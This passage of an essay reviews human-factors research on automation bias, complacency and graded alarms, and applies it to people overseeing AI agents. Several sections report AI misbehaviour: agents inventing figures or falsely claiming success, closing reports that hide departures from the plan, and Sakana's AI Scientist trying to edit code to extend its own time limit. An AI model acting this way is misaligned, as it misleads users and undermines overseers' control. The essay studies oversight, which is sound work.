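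The survey can't establish this, because interruptions also make people forget to check. Pilots may also have overstated how carefully they follow the manual. Even so, a procedure needs a cue, such as the start of a descent, and the manager has none when her agent switches to a copy. The simplest rule for her would be to check the source and date of every figure she sends to the board, whether or not the report mentions a problem.

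### Fewer modes

Sarter and Woods's first suggestion was to reduce the number and complexity of modes, which removes the need to notice a change. They acknowledged that designers face pressure to add modes and complexity, because customers want different features and different conditions call for different methods. Mauro and colleagues found that pilots gave worse explanations as the automation in a scenario became more complex, which supports the suggestion. But the researchers judged each scenario's complexity themselves and did not compare simpler and more complex versions of the same system.

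An agent's user can remove a mode more easily than a pilot can. The manager could tell her agent never to use a copy for figures that go to the board, and to leave the Asia row empty if the live database is down. She would then lose the $2.3 million figure, which might have been good enough for a rough comparison. For the board, an empty row is safer because readers can see that something is missing. The instruction works only if the agent can tell when it has received a copy, so the tool would have to label its data or stop switching to the copy automatically.

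## Automation bias and complacency

Even if the manager forbids her agent to use copies, she still has to decide how closely to check what it sends her. Complacency means checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it can persist even when contrary evidence is clearly visible. The two often occur together. If the agent fails often and the manager never opens the Asia table, she is complacent, and she has also relied on the agent's total instead of her own judgment.

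### When checking less is reasonable

"Automation bias" and "complacency" both imply that the user made a mistake, but missing a failure doesn't prove that she did. If a manager checks reports only in months when the Asia database has been unstable, a wrong figure will eventually get past her in a quiet month through bad luck rather than complacency. To show complacency, researchers would have to know how often the machine fails, how long a check takes and how much damage a missed failure does, and then show that people check less than those factors justify.

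Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note that researchers disagree on what complacency is and how to measure it. They cite Moray's objection that the word blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool, and Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save their attention for other work.

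Users of AI give similar reasons. *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users before its experiment, and they said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they had confidence in the AI. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A good record justifies less checking only if the user would have noticed any failures. Another user noticed that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and took this as a reminder to verify things.

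### Omission and commission errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's wrong advice even though more reliable evidence contradicts it. (Sarter and Woods used the same words for mode errors, in a slightly different sense.) Alberdi and colleagues connect these errors to Meyer's terms, reliance and compliance. People who rely too much on a silent aid make omission errors, and people who comply too readily with a wrong warning make commission errors.

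A written report can cause both errors at once. If the agent invents a figure for Asia and reports worldwide sales of $9.8 million, the manager doesn't rerun the Asia query, which is an omission error. She also sends the board the false total, which is a commission error if the database in front of her shows something else. The commission error would be easier to avoid, because she would only have to compare one number with its source rather than look for a problem that nobody mentioned.

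### The founding experiments

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

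After about 20 minutes, people using the system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So people using the constant system were still able to notice failures, but it seems to have led them to spend their attention on the steering and the fuel instead.

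The experiment does not prove complacency by the stricter standard, because it did not establish how much monitoring would have been right. Someone who steers better by watching the gauges less may have made a sensible trade. The experiment does show that people respond to how predictable a machine seems as well as to how often it fails. That is a concern for users of an agent that performs consistently, although the manager is reading a finished report, not monitoring gauges while steering a plane.

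Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested omission and commission errors with students in another flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, they followed it about 65% of the time.

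These students had accurate evidence and knew it was accurate, so ignorance of the aid's limits cannot explain their errors. But Alberdi and colleagues note that when the aid was working properly, people who had it gave more correct responses than people who didn't. Whether the aid was worth having would therefore depend on how often it failed and how much harm each error caused.

### An explanation based on attention

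In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency both come from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, as in the 1993 experiment. People shift their attention to the work that only they can do, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the safer this seems.

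Automation bias also involves attention. Some people who follow wrong advice never look at the evidence against it. Others look at it without taking it in, like the officers of the Royal Majesty, who copied coordinates from a screen that also displayed "DR". Software that records whether a user opened the relevant file would therefore miss the second group.

According to the review, experts and teams are susceptible too. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A company could tell every employee that agents make mistakes and that their work needs checking, and still see little change. Skitka's students likewise followed an aid that they knew to be fallible.

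### When complacency is the wrong explanation

Alberdi and colleagues think designers blame complacency too readily. Their main case is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images clinicians examine for breast cancer. The marks are meant to draw attention to areas the clinician might overlook when deciding whether to recall a woman for further tests. Earlier studies had found that the software helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it prevented some errors and caused others, depending on the clinician and the case. It could do both even when clinicians said they mistrusted it.

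They suggest several ways this could happen. For example, a developer makes the software more sensitive to catch more cancers, which usually makes it mark more harmless areas too. Clinicians then spend time working out why it marked each area, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. As a result, they may miss a cancer without trusting the software at all.

Clinicians may also start to require stronger evidence before acting, without noticing the change. Working alone, a clinician might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious feature. With the software available, the same clinician may wait to see whether it marks the feature, and do nothing if it doesn't. Because each decision feels like the clinician's own, a warning about over-reliance or a promise to be careful might not change it.

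Alberdi and colleagues' diagram of these mechanisms is a set of conjectures, and they say it is incomplete. It matters for agents because the mechanisms call for different remedies. If a developer misses a defect because she spent the afternoon investigating false alarms, reducing false alarms would help her more than warning her about complacency.

### Programmers who supervise a coding agent

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested how people oversee an agent. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks, such as calculating what gym members owed. A coding agent wrote the program for each task. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the work over, they had to run a set of hidden checks and get a pass.

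The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect, so the checks failed and a comment explained why. In the introduction, the researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

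Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, the programmers in the study resolved 28 (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found and repaired the defect, so it revealed very little about whether the program still contained one.

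Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. But people used the scale differently, so the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other.

The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate and breathing, none of which reliably distinguished resolved defects from missed ones. Time on task did, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer they spent looking.

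Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### How the defects got through

Very few participants simply accepted the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks. The researchers traced what happened in each case:

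| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants resolved this defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes that were scheduled back to back, and only 1 of 12 participants caught the error.

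Only the six cases in the first row look like complacency in the ordinary sense of not bothering to check. In the 23 cases below them, people checked in a way that could not have revealed the problem, and some asked the agent itself to "check" the code. One participant said he assumed the solution was correct because the tests and required checks had passed. The five people who produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it fit the attentional account, because they looked at the evidence without taking it in.

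The sales manager could make the same mistake by checking only that the three regional figures add up to the total. An invented Asia figure would pass that check.

The experiment can't show whether participants checked less than they should have, because little depended on the result. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would have checked more if they had been important. Their high confidence is harder to excuse, because someone who skips a check to save time can still admit that the work may be wrong.

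### Alertness after a visible failure

Overall, an obvious defect did not make people more careful with the next task, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious defect in the same round of three tasks, and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because every participant completed two rounds, so in the second round even those who met the silent defect first had already seen a failure in the previous round.

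The gap mentioned earlier appeared only when the researchers separated the tasks by timing. Straight after a visible failure, 12 of 24 were resolved, compared with 1 of 11 after a correct task. (These add up to 13 of 35, one fewer than the 40% implies.) The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

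But if the alertness had only worn off, participants should have returned to their usual rate of about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Something else probably contributed, such as chance or weaker programmers among the six people in that group. It is plausible that alertness fades quickly, and this fits the 1993 experiment, but the group was too small to establish how quickly.

The visible failure also came from an external check that participants had to pass before continuing, so they could not ignore it and did not have to decide whether to believe it. An agent that writes "I could not complete the Asia query" gives a weaker signal, because the reader can overlook or doubt it. But an honest admission might make the reader trust the agent's later reports more. The experiment tests neither possibility, because the agent never announced a failure itself.

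### People who correct or follow AI suggestions

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reviews the wider evidence. It reports automation bias in several kinds of work with AI, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task, the software's design and whether people are accountable for the result.

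In one experiment, 2,784 participants labeled data with the help of suggestions that they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, and also if they had a favorable attitude toward AI.

The effect of effort could be reasonable, because the more effort a correction takes, the fewer errors are worth correcting. The effect of attitude is better evidence of bias. Liking AI does not make its suggestions more accurate, so people who saw suggestions of the same quality had no reason to check them differently unless their attitudes reflected relevant experience.

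Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot's opinions influenced both the text and what the writers believed afterward. That would make a writer's later check of the text less independent, because the writer has already moved toward the chatbot's view.

Over longer periods, people may also lose the skill they need to check automated work. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumors without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in operators who no longer practice. The study concerned AI-assisted diagnosis, not agents, and Bengio and colleagues say research on such effects is still at an early stage. A similar decline would matter to the manager if she were the only person in her office who could still compile the sales figures by hand.

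### Models that defer to their tools

An agent is also a user of automation when it reads a tool's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models show the same kind of deference. They asked 11 model configurations from four vendors to look for security holes in short programs, with notes from an automatic analyzer. Some notes were false. A false assurance claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

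False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models tended to look for a check and find it when told that it was missing, but often just repeated the claim when told that it was there.

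The chat model did better when Liu and Gao had it examine each claim in a separate step, refuting 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Its main failing was therefore that it had not checked the claims. The deference was not universal, and its size varied between models and code samples.

This may help explain why agents handle an explicit error better than a false claim of success. A success code gives the model a reason to stop looking for problems. The manager may then trust the agent's report in the same way, so neither of them checks the table that came back empty.

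### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on an AI's advice, including one that asked for a decision before it showed the advice. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance among the 199 participants more than explanations of the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, which is a problem for a company that wants customers to keep using its product.

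People can also follow such a procedure without gaining much from it. Clinicians using the mammography software were supposed to examine the images unaided first, and were not supposed to reverse a decision to recall a woman because the software had marked nothing. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a clinician may instead leave a doubtful case as "no recall" and wait for the software, which then in effect makes the decision.

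With an agent, the larger difficulty is that checking the report by compiling it herself first would mean the manager doing the work she wanted to avoid. She could instead write down a rough range, such as "Asia is usually between $2.3 million and $2.8 million", and investigate any figure outside it. That would take seconds and might catch a missing region, but it would not catch the invented $2.5 million, which an agent could easily choose because it looks normal.

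The same remedy did little for models. When Liu and Gao had a model judge the code before it saw the notes, its accuracy under false assurances rose by only about 5 points, which could be due to chance. A separate step that checked each note and listed the refuted ones helped more, raising the chat model's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new code. With a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Instructions were less dependable. The most promising one, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but by only about 8 points on new code, which was not significant.

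### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that people can check more when they have a reason to, and that employers should be careful about what they measure, since an employee judged mainly on speed has little reason to spend five minutes on a check.

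Making someone accountable for work doesn't give them the knowledge to check it. The beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved only 2 of their 12 silent defects, but they were not correspondingly less confident than the experienced programmers. One participant said that he understood the expected output but not all of the code, so he accepted the code and ran the tests. A company that makes such a person sign off on an agent's work can blame them for errors they may be unable to find. The paper likewise concludes that asking for a user's final approval does not amount to meaningful responsibility.

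### Practice with failures

Experiencing automation failures seems to reduce complacency more than hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

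The programmers also improved after they learned of their own mistakes. Between the two rounds of tasks, they saw how their first three programs had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second round they chose better checks and recognized more of the evidence. They recognized the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31% in the first round.

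Practice with the tasks may explain some of this improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback. Suspicion may also explain some of it. One participant said that after failing a task, he thought there might be a trap in the questions. His suspicion was justified, since a third of the tasks contained one, but it might not last through months of correct work. The participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so even those who checked better had not learned to tell when they had missed something.

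Companies could make such experience a regular part of work. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", which test from time to time whether employees notice an AI's mistakes. In these drills, people spend time on false leads, and a planted error could escape into real work. Someone who plants a wrong Asia figure in the September report has to make sure it never reaches the board. A drill with last year's reports would be safer. It would also let the manager judge 12 reports in an afternoon, while her agent would take a year to produce that many.

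### Making the check cheaper

Because people want to save time, another remedy may be to make the AI's answers easier to check and correct. In the labeling experiment, people corrected more of the AI's errors when correction took less effort. Liu and Gao also cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem alone.

For coding agents, *Looks Fine to Me* proposes that software explain what a passing check does and does not establish and point out untested requirements. In the billing task, a line such as "No test includes a refund" would have directed participants to the defect. The paper does not test this idea. It also depends on the software recognizing the gap, and people would soon skip a generic list of untested cases as they do other caveats.

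For the sales report, a simpler version would have ordinary software print the latest sale date, the row count and last month's row count beside each region's total. The manager would then need perhaps 30 seconds to notice an empty Asia table, half a table or a copy that stopped on September 24. In the earlier calculation, a 5-minute check was worth doing only if fewer than 95.8% of success reports were right. For a 30-second check that finds the same failures, that threshold rises to 99.6%, so checking almost every report would make sense. The software has to take these values from the database, not the model, because an agent that invents a sales figure could invent a row count to match.

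## Graded warnings and hedged wording

Row counts and dates help a manager check a figure, but she still has to decide which figures to check. An agent could help by stating how sure it is of each one. Most alarms can't do this because they are either on or off, so engineers have experimented with alarms that also show how likely a fault is.

### Alarms with several levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. An ordinary alarm has one threshold and sounds when a measurement crosses it. A likelihood alarm has several, each with its own color or message, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. The operator learns more about what the sensor measured, although the sensor is no more accurate. Such alarms might also weaken the cry-wolf effect. A yellow warning means only that something might be wrong, so people may not count it as an error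 when nothing is wrong.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 participants, all students, ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm system checked 100 containers for a product that was too heavy. About 30 containers were faulty, and every system raised 68 alerts. The students had to decide whether to click "repair" without any other information about the container. They knew from practice and from the researchers how often each kind of alert was right.

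| Alarm system | Message | Alerts | Alerts that were right | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | "Too high" | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels, including "ok" | "Potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| | "Too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels, including "ok" | "Potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| | "Probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | "Too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with an on-off alarm, and fewer still with four, mainly because they repaired fewer good containers. The numbers of missed faults and completed orders did not differ reliably between the systems, so the extra levels did not noticeably free up attention. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, graded warnings did help people with the ordering task. People responded to 70% of on-off alarms, 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings.

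The students lost as much from an unnecessary repair as from a missed fault, so they were right to ignore alerts with an 18% chance of being true, even though about six of those 34 alerts were real. For the sales manager, the earlier calculation showed that a five-minute check of a failure report was worthwhile even if only one report in 24 was right. She should therefore investigate an 18% warning, and mild wording would do harm if it led her to skip one.

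More levels may not be necessary. *Do we really need more stages?* also tested an on-off alarm with a higher threshold, which sounded only when the four-level system would have displayed one of its top two messages. The higher threshold kept this alarm from announcing some faults, but people responded to nearly all of its alarms and missed fewer faults with it than with any other system. Most users of the four-level system ignored its lowest level, so they treated that system much like the higher-threshold alarm. The cockpit study by Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from an extra level.

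### People who ignored the degree of certainty

The students in the plant simulation had only the alert to rely on. A manager who opens the sales table must combine the agent's report with her own impression. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied how well people do this.

Participants saw images of blue and orange dots, in a ratio of about 52 to 48, and judged which color had more dots. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid. The aid was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. In the first experiment, a message such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14" appeared before each image, and a higher number meant stronger evidence. The second experiment left out the number. The third restored it and added points for correct answers. After every image, participants learned whether they had been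 right.

| Experiment | Participants | What the aid displayed | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Gain in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Color and strength of evidence | About 84% | About 90% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 37 | Color only | About 85% | About 90% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 36 | Color and strength of evidence, with points | About 84% | About 90% | 0.58 |

The differences between the gains are small enough to be due to chance. In all three experiments, people using the aid did worse than they would have by accepting all its judgments, which were right 93% of the time.

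They could have done better still. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and someone weighs their evidence perfectly, the combined detection score is:

*d′* combined = √(*d′* person² + *d′* aid²)

Participants scored about 2.0 alone and the aid scored 3.0, so a perfect combination would have scored 3.6, or about 96% correct. With the aid, they reached only about 2.5. After hearing the aid's judgment, they shifted their decision threshold toward it only about half as far as they should have. A simple rule would have helped, such as following the aid when its number was high and trusting their own eyes otherwise. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the number to save effort, but the data don't show why.

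Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated the task with the strength of evidence given as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression, or words combined with a spatial display. People used the aid about equally badly with all of them, so the choice of format probably doesn't explain the poor results with "2.14".

People also failed to make better use of more reliable aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 60% aid did not help people, but their results with it were close to the best possible because it deserved little weight. They wasted far more of the information the 96% aid gave them. People seem to do better with human partners, since *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that pairs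 of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than people with an aid did.

These results are discouraging for attempts to cure over-reliance with better phrasing, but they don't rule it out. The participants used the aid too little, but like over-reliant users, they did not adjust to how strong the evidence was. Wording can reduce over-reliance only if readers trust doubtful answers less than certain ones, and five formats failed to get people to use such differences well.

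The students in the plant simulation did adjust, perhaps because they had no impression of their own to rely on. They also had only a few levels to learn and knew how often each was right, whereas nobody had explained how much more reliable a 2.14 was than a 1.14. If that is why they adjusted, a note that the agent is "85% confident" in the Asia figure will help the manager only if she knows how often figures with that rating have been right before.

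### Hedged answers from language models

People often ask a language model about things they can't judge themselves, which makes them more like the students in the plant simulation. Wording then seems to matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
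| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A model that means the same thing by "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore get different reactions.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges also lead to better decisions. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less, relied less on its wrong answers and gave more correct answers.

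Readers tend to trust unhedged answers too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

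The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates came closer to that confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5. They answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly because the researchers had included many that the models were unsure of. Readers who expected ordinary questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy even if they judged the explanations sensibly.

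*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the effect of hedges depends on where they are placed. People decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged every incorrect contribution and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%. This is close to the best that hedging could do, because the researchers knew which contributions were wrong, and people still accepted about a third of them. When the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty, some landed on correct contributions and made people doubt those too.

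People may also rely on an indication of uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, marks on the relations between claims, and a rating for the whole answer. People agreed with the AI more when words were marked. When relations were marked, they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty.

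A model's account of its own confidence is often wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) also found that models use few hedges unless asked to. In one study it describes, models gave their explanations an average confidence of 94% regardless of quality. A manager who used hedges to decide what to check would therefore get the least help with the hardest work.

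### A failed step and a doubtful answer

These experiments concern answers that might be wrong. A timeout is different because the agent has a record of it. If the agent writes "The Asia data may be incomplete" after three timeouts, it expresses doubt about something it has good evidence for. Better calibration would not improve that sentence, since the agent only has to report what the tool returned.

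Hedges are more useful for unsignalled failures. If the Asia query returns an empty table, the agent can't be sure whether the database failed or the region had no sales. It could write, "The Asia query returned no rows. This is probably an error, because Asia had $2.5 million in sales in August." The first sentence states what happened, and only the explanation is hedged. Agents don't always report an empty result this openly. When the tool returned no data in the main tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model answered dishonestly about 5% to 8% of the time, depending on the prompt.

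None of the experiments described here gave readers differently worded reports of the same failed step and measured what the readers did next. Mittal and colleagues came closest by asking users to rate agents' failures. But each participant first read a card with the failure's name, its definition and an example, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed the failure in an agent's own report.

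### Three wordings of the same timeout

Suppose the Asia query times out three times and the sales agent leaves the region out of the total. It could report this in three ways:

| Wording | Report |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "The $7.3 million total leaves out Asia because the Asia database timed out three times." |
| Hedge | "Total sales were $7.3 million, although the Asia data may be incomplete." |
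| Buried caveat | "The September report is complete. Total sales were $7.3 million. Europe led with $4.1 million, followed by the Americas with $3.2 million. Both regions had a steady month. Please note that the Asia query timed out." |

Going by the evidence on alarms, the manager will usually act on the plain statement if such statements have been right before. The students in the plant simulation responded to all 16 alerts in the category that was right 88% of the time. It is conjecture that this carries over from a colored alert with a repair button to a sentence in a report. With the plain statement, she can also label the total "Europe and the Americas" even if she can't reach the database.

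The experiments on models' answers suggest that she will trust the total less if the warning is hedged, but whether she will act on that doubt is conjecture. "May be incomplete" could mean that the total is missing a few late orders, which she might reasonably accept, or a whole region. The students in the plant simulation acted on only 1 of 34 "potentially too high" alerts when there were four alert levels and 12 of 52 when there were three, but they knew that these alerts were usually false alarms. If her agent wrote "may be incomplete" only after real timeouts, she might learn to take the phrase as seriously as the plain statement.

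The buried caveat contains the same fact as the plain statement, but we have the least evidence about how people would read it. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra text raises confidence, which suggests that the details about Europe and the Americas would make the report more convincing. But they put their hedges at the start, so they did not test a caveat at the end. The manager might stop reading after "complete", or might copy the total without taking in the caveat, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their coordinates, though both are conjecture. Even if she read to the end, she would have to work out that the last sentence contradicts the first.

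The four-field format that Zhu and colleagues tested might prevent this, because it puts the limitation on its own line. But their annotators had the record of the failure when they scored the reports, so the scores don't show whether a hurried manager would notice that line.

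## Differences between alarm systems and agents that limit the comparison

A manager who reads her agent's report is not in quite the same position as a pilot or a ship's officer. The comparison between alarms and agents' reports is an argument by analogy with six premises:

1. The warning comes from a sensor that is separate from the part that failed.
2. The person who receives it is trained and on watch.
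3. That person gets enough warnings, with feedback, to learn how often they are right.
4. The warnings stay about as reliable as they were when the person learned this.
5. The person can respond to a warning but can't question it.
6. The faults come from a known list.

The conclusion is that people will respond to agents' failure reports much as operators respond to alarms.

If a premise is false for agents, the conclusion may still be true, but we have less reason to believe it. The older findings are too pessimistic if users of agents would do better than operators did, too optimistic if they would do worse, and uninformative if they give no reason to expect either.

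### 1. A separate sensor

A smoke detector is separate from the stove, so it still works when the stove is on fire. An agent reports on its own work, so the same mistake can affect both the work and the report. If it mistakes an empty table for zero sales, it will report zero sales without warning that the data may be missing.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' closing reports with the logs kept by the surrounding software in thousands of real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out the rest is not a fault in itself, since readers don't need to know every file an agent opened. But the share was about the same whether or not the work later needed correction, so a reader can't use it to tell good work from bad. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely the further the agent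 had departed from it, which is when a reader most needs to know what it did.

Alarm systems are not always separate either, as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty and the valve light at Three Mile Island show, so this difference is a weak objection to comparing agents with those accidents. It still limits the comparison with the experiments on false alarms and misses. Dixon's students, for example, had a gauge beside the aid that was hard to read but always correct.

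Separate checks can restore part of what is missing, depending on where their evidence comes from:

| Check on the Asia figure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The log of tool calls | The query timed out and the agent invented a figure | The query returned a success code and an empty table |
| A row count and latest date, taken from the database by ordinary software | The table is empty or old | The database itself lacks some orders |
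| The Asia office's own total | A wrong figure, whatever the cause | An error in a source that both totals share |

Smyth and colleagues used the first kind of check, which can detect when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, but not when it opened a file and failed to understand it.

The agent must also be unable to change the check. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recall that Sakana AI set a time limit on experiments run by its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

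The older findings on alarms are too optimistic for people who have no separate way to check an agent's failure reports, because those studies mostly describe people who could consult a source more trustworthy than the alarm.

### 2. A trained operator on watch

Many users of agents have no training in supervising machines, and they read the report after the work has stopped. But much of the laboratory evidence also comes from people without professional training. The students in Dixon's study had only 20 practice trials, so the effects they showed do not depend on years of control-room experience.

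Reading afterward even has advantages, because the manager isn't subject to the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display and doesn't have to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork on how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent beforehand with instructions and limits, monitoring it during the run, and auditing its work afterward. The laboratory team ran its agents and then examined the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching them continuously.

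In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the results fell within the accepted range and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. The error was found only when the agent's steps were reviewed.

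A reader without training might have read the same steps and seen nothing wrong. The steps can also take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words when asked which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. Monitoring them live would be even harder, because an agent can change its plan while the user is trying to understand the last step.

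Better displays have helped only a little. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps. A new interface made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that links a web agent's answers to evidence, with people whose task was to check those answers. When the agent was wrong, people with the tool submitted a correct answer in 67.9% of trials, compared with 60.7% for people without it, so even with the tool they failed about a third of the time. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with the tool and 75.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

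The older findings therefore overstate how much fatigue and time pressure hinder the reader, and also how likely the reader is to recognize a fault. The second error matters more for the sales manager, since extra time won't help her if she doesn't know what to look for.

### 3. Enough warnings, with feedback

A user can learn how far to trust an agent's success reports only if she finds out when they are false. None of the studies discussed here measured how often users find out.

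*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the data leave out false claims of success that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without comment.

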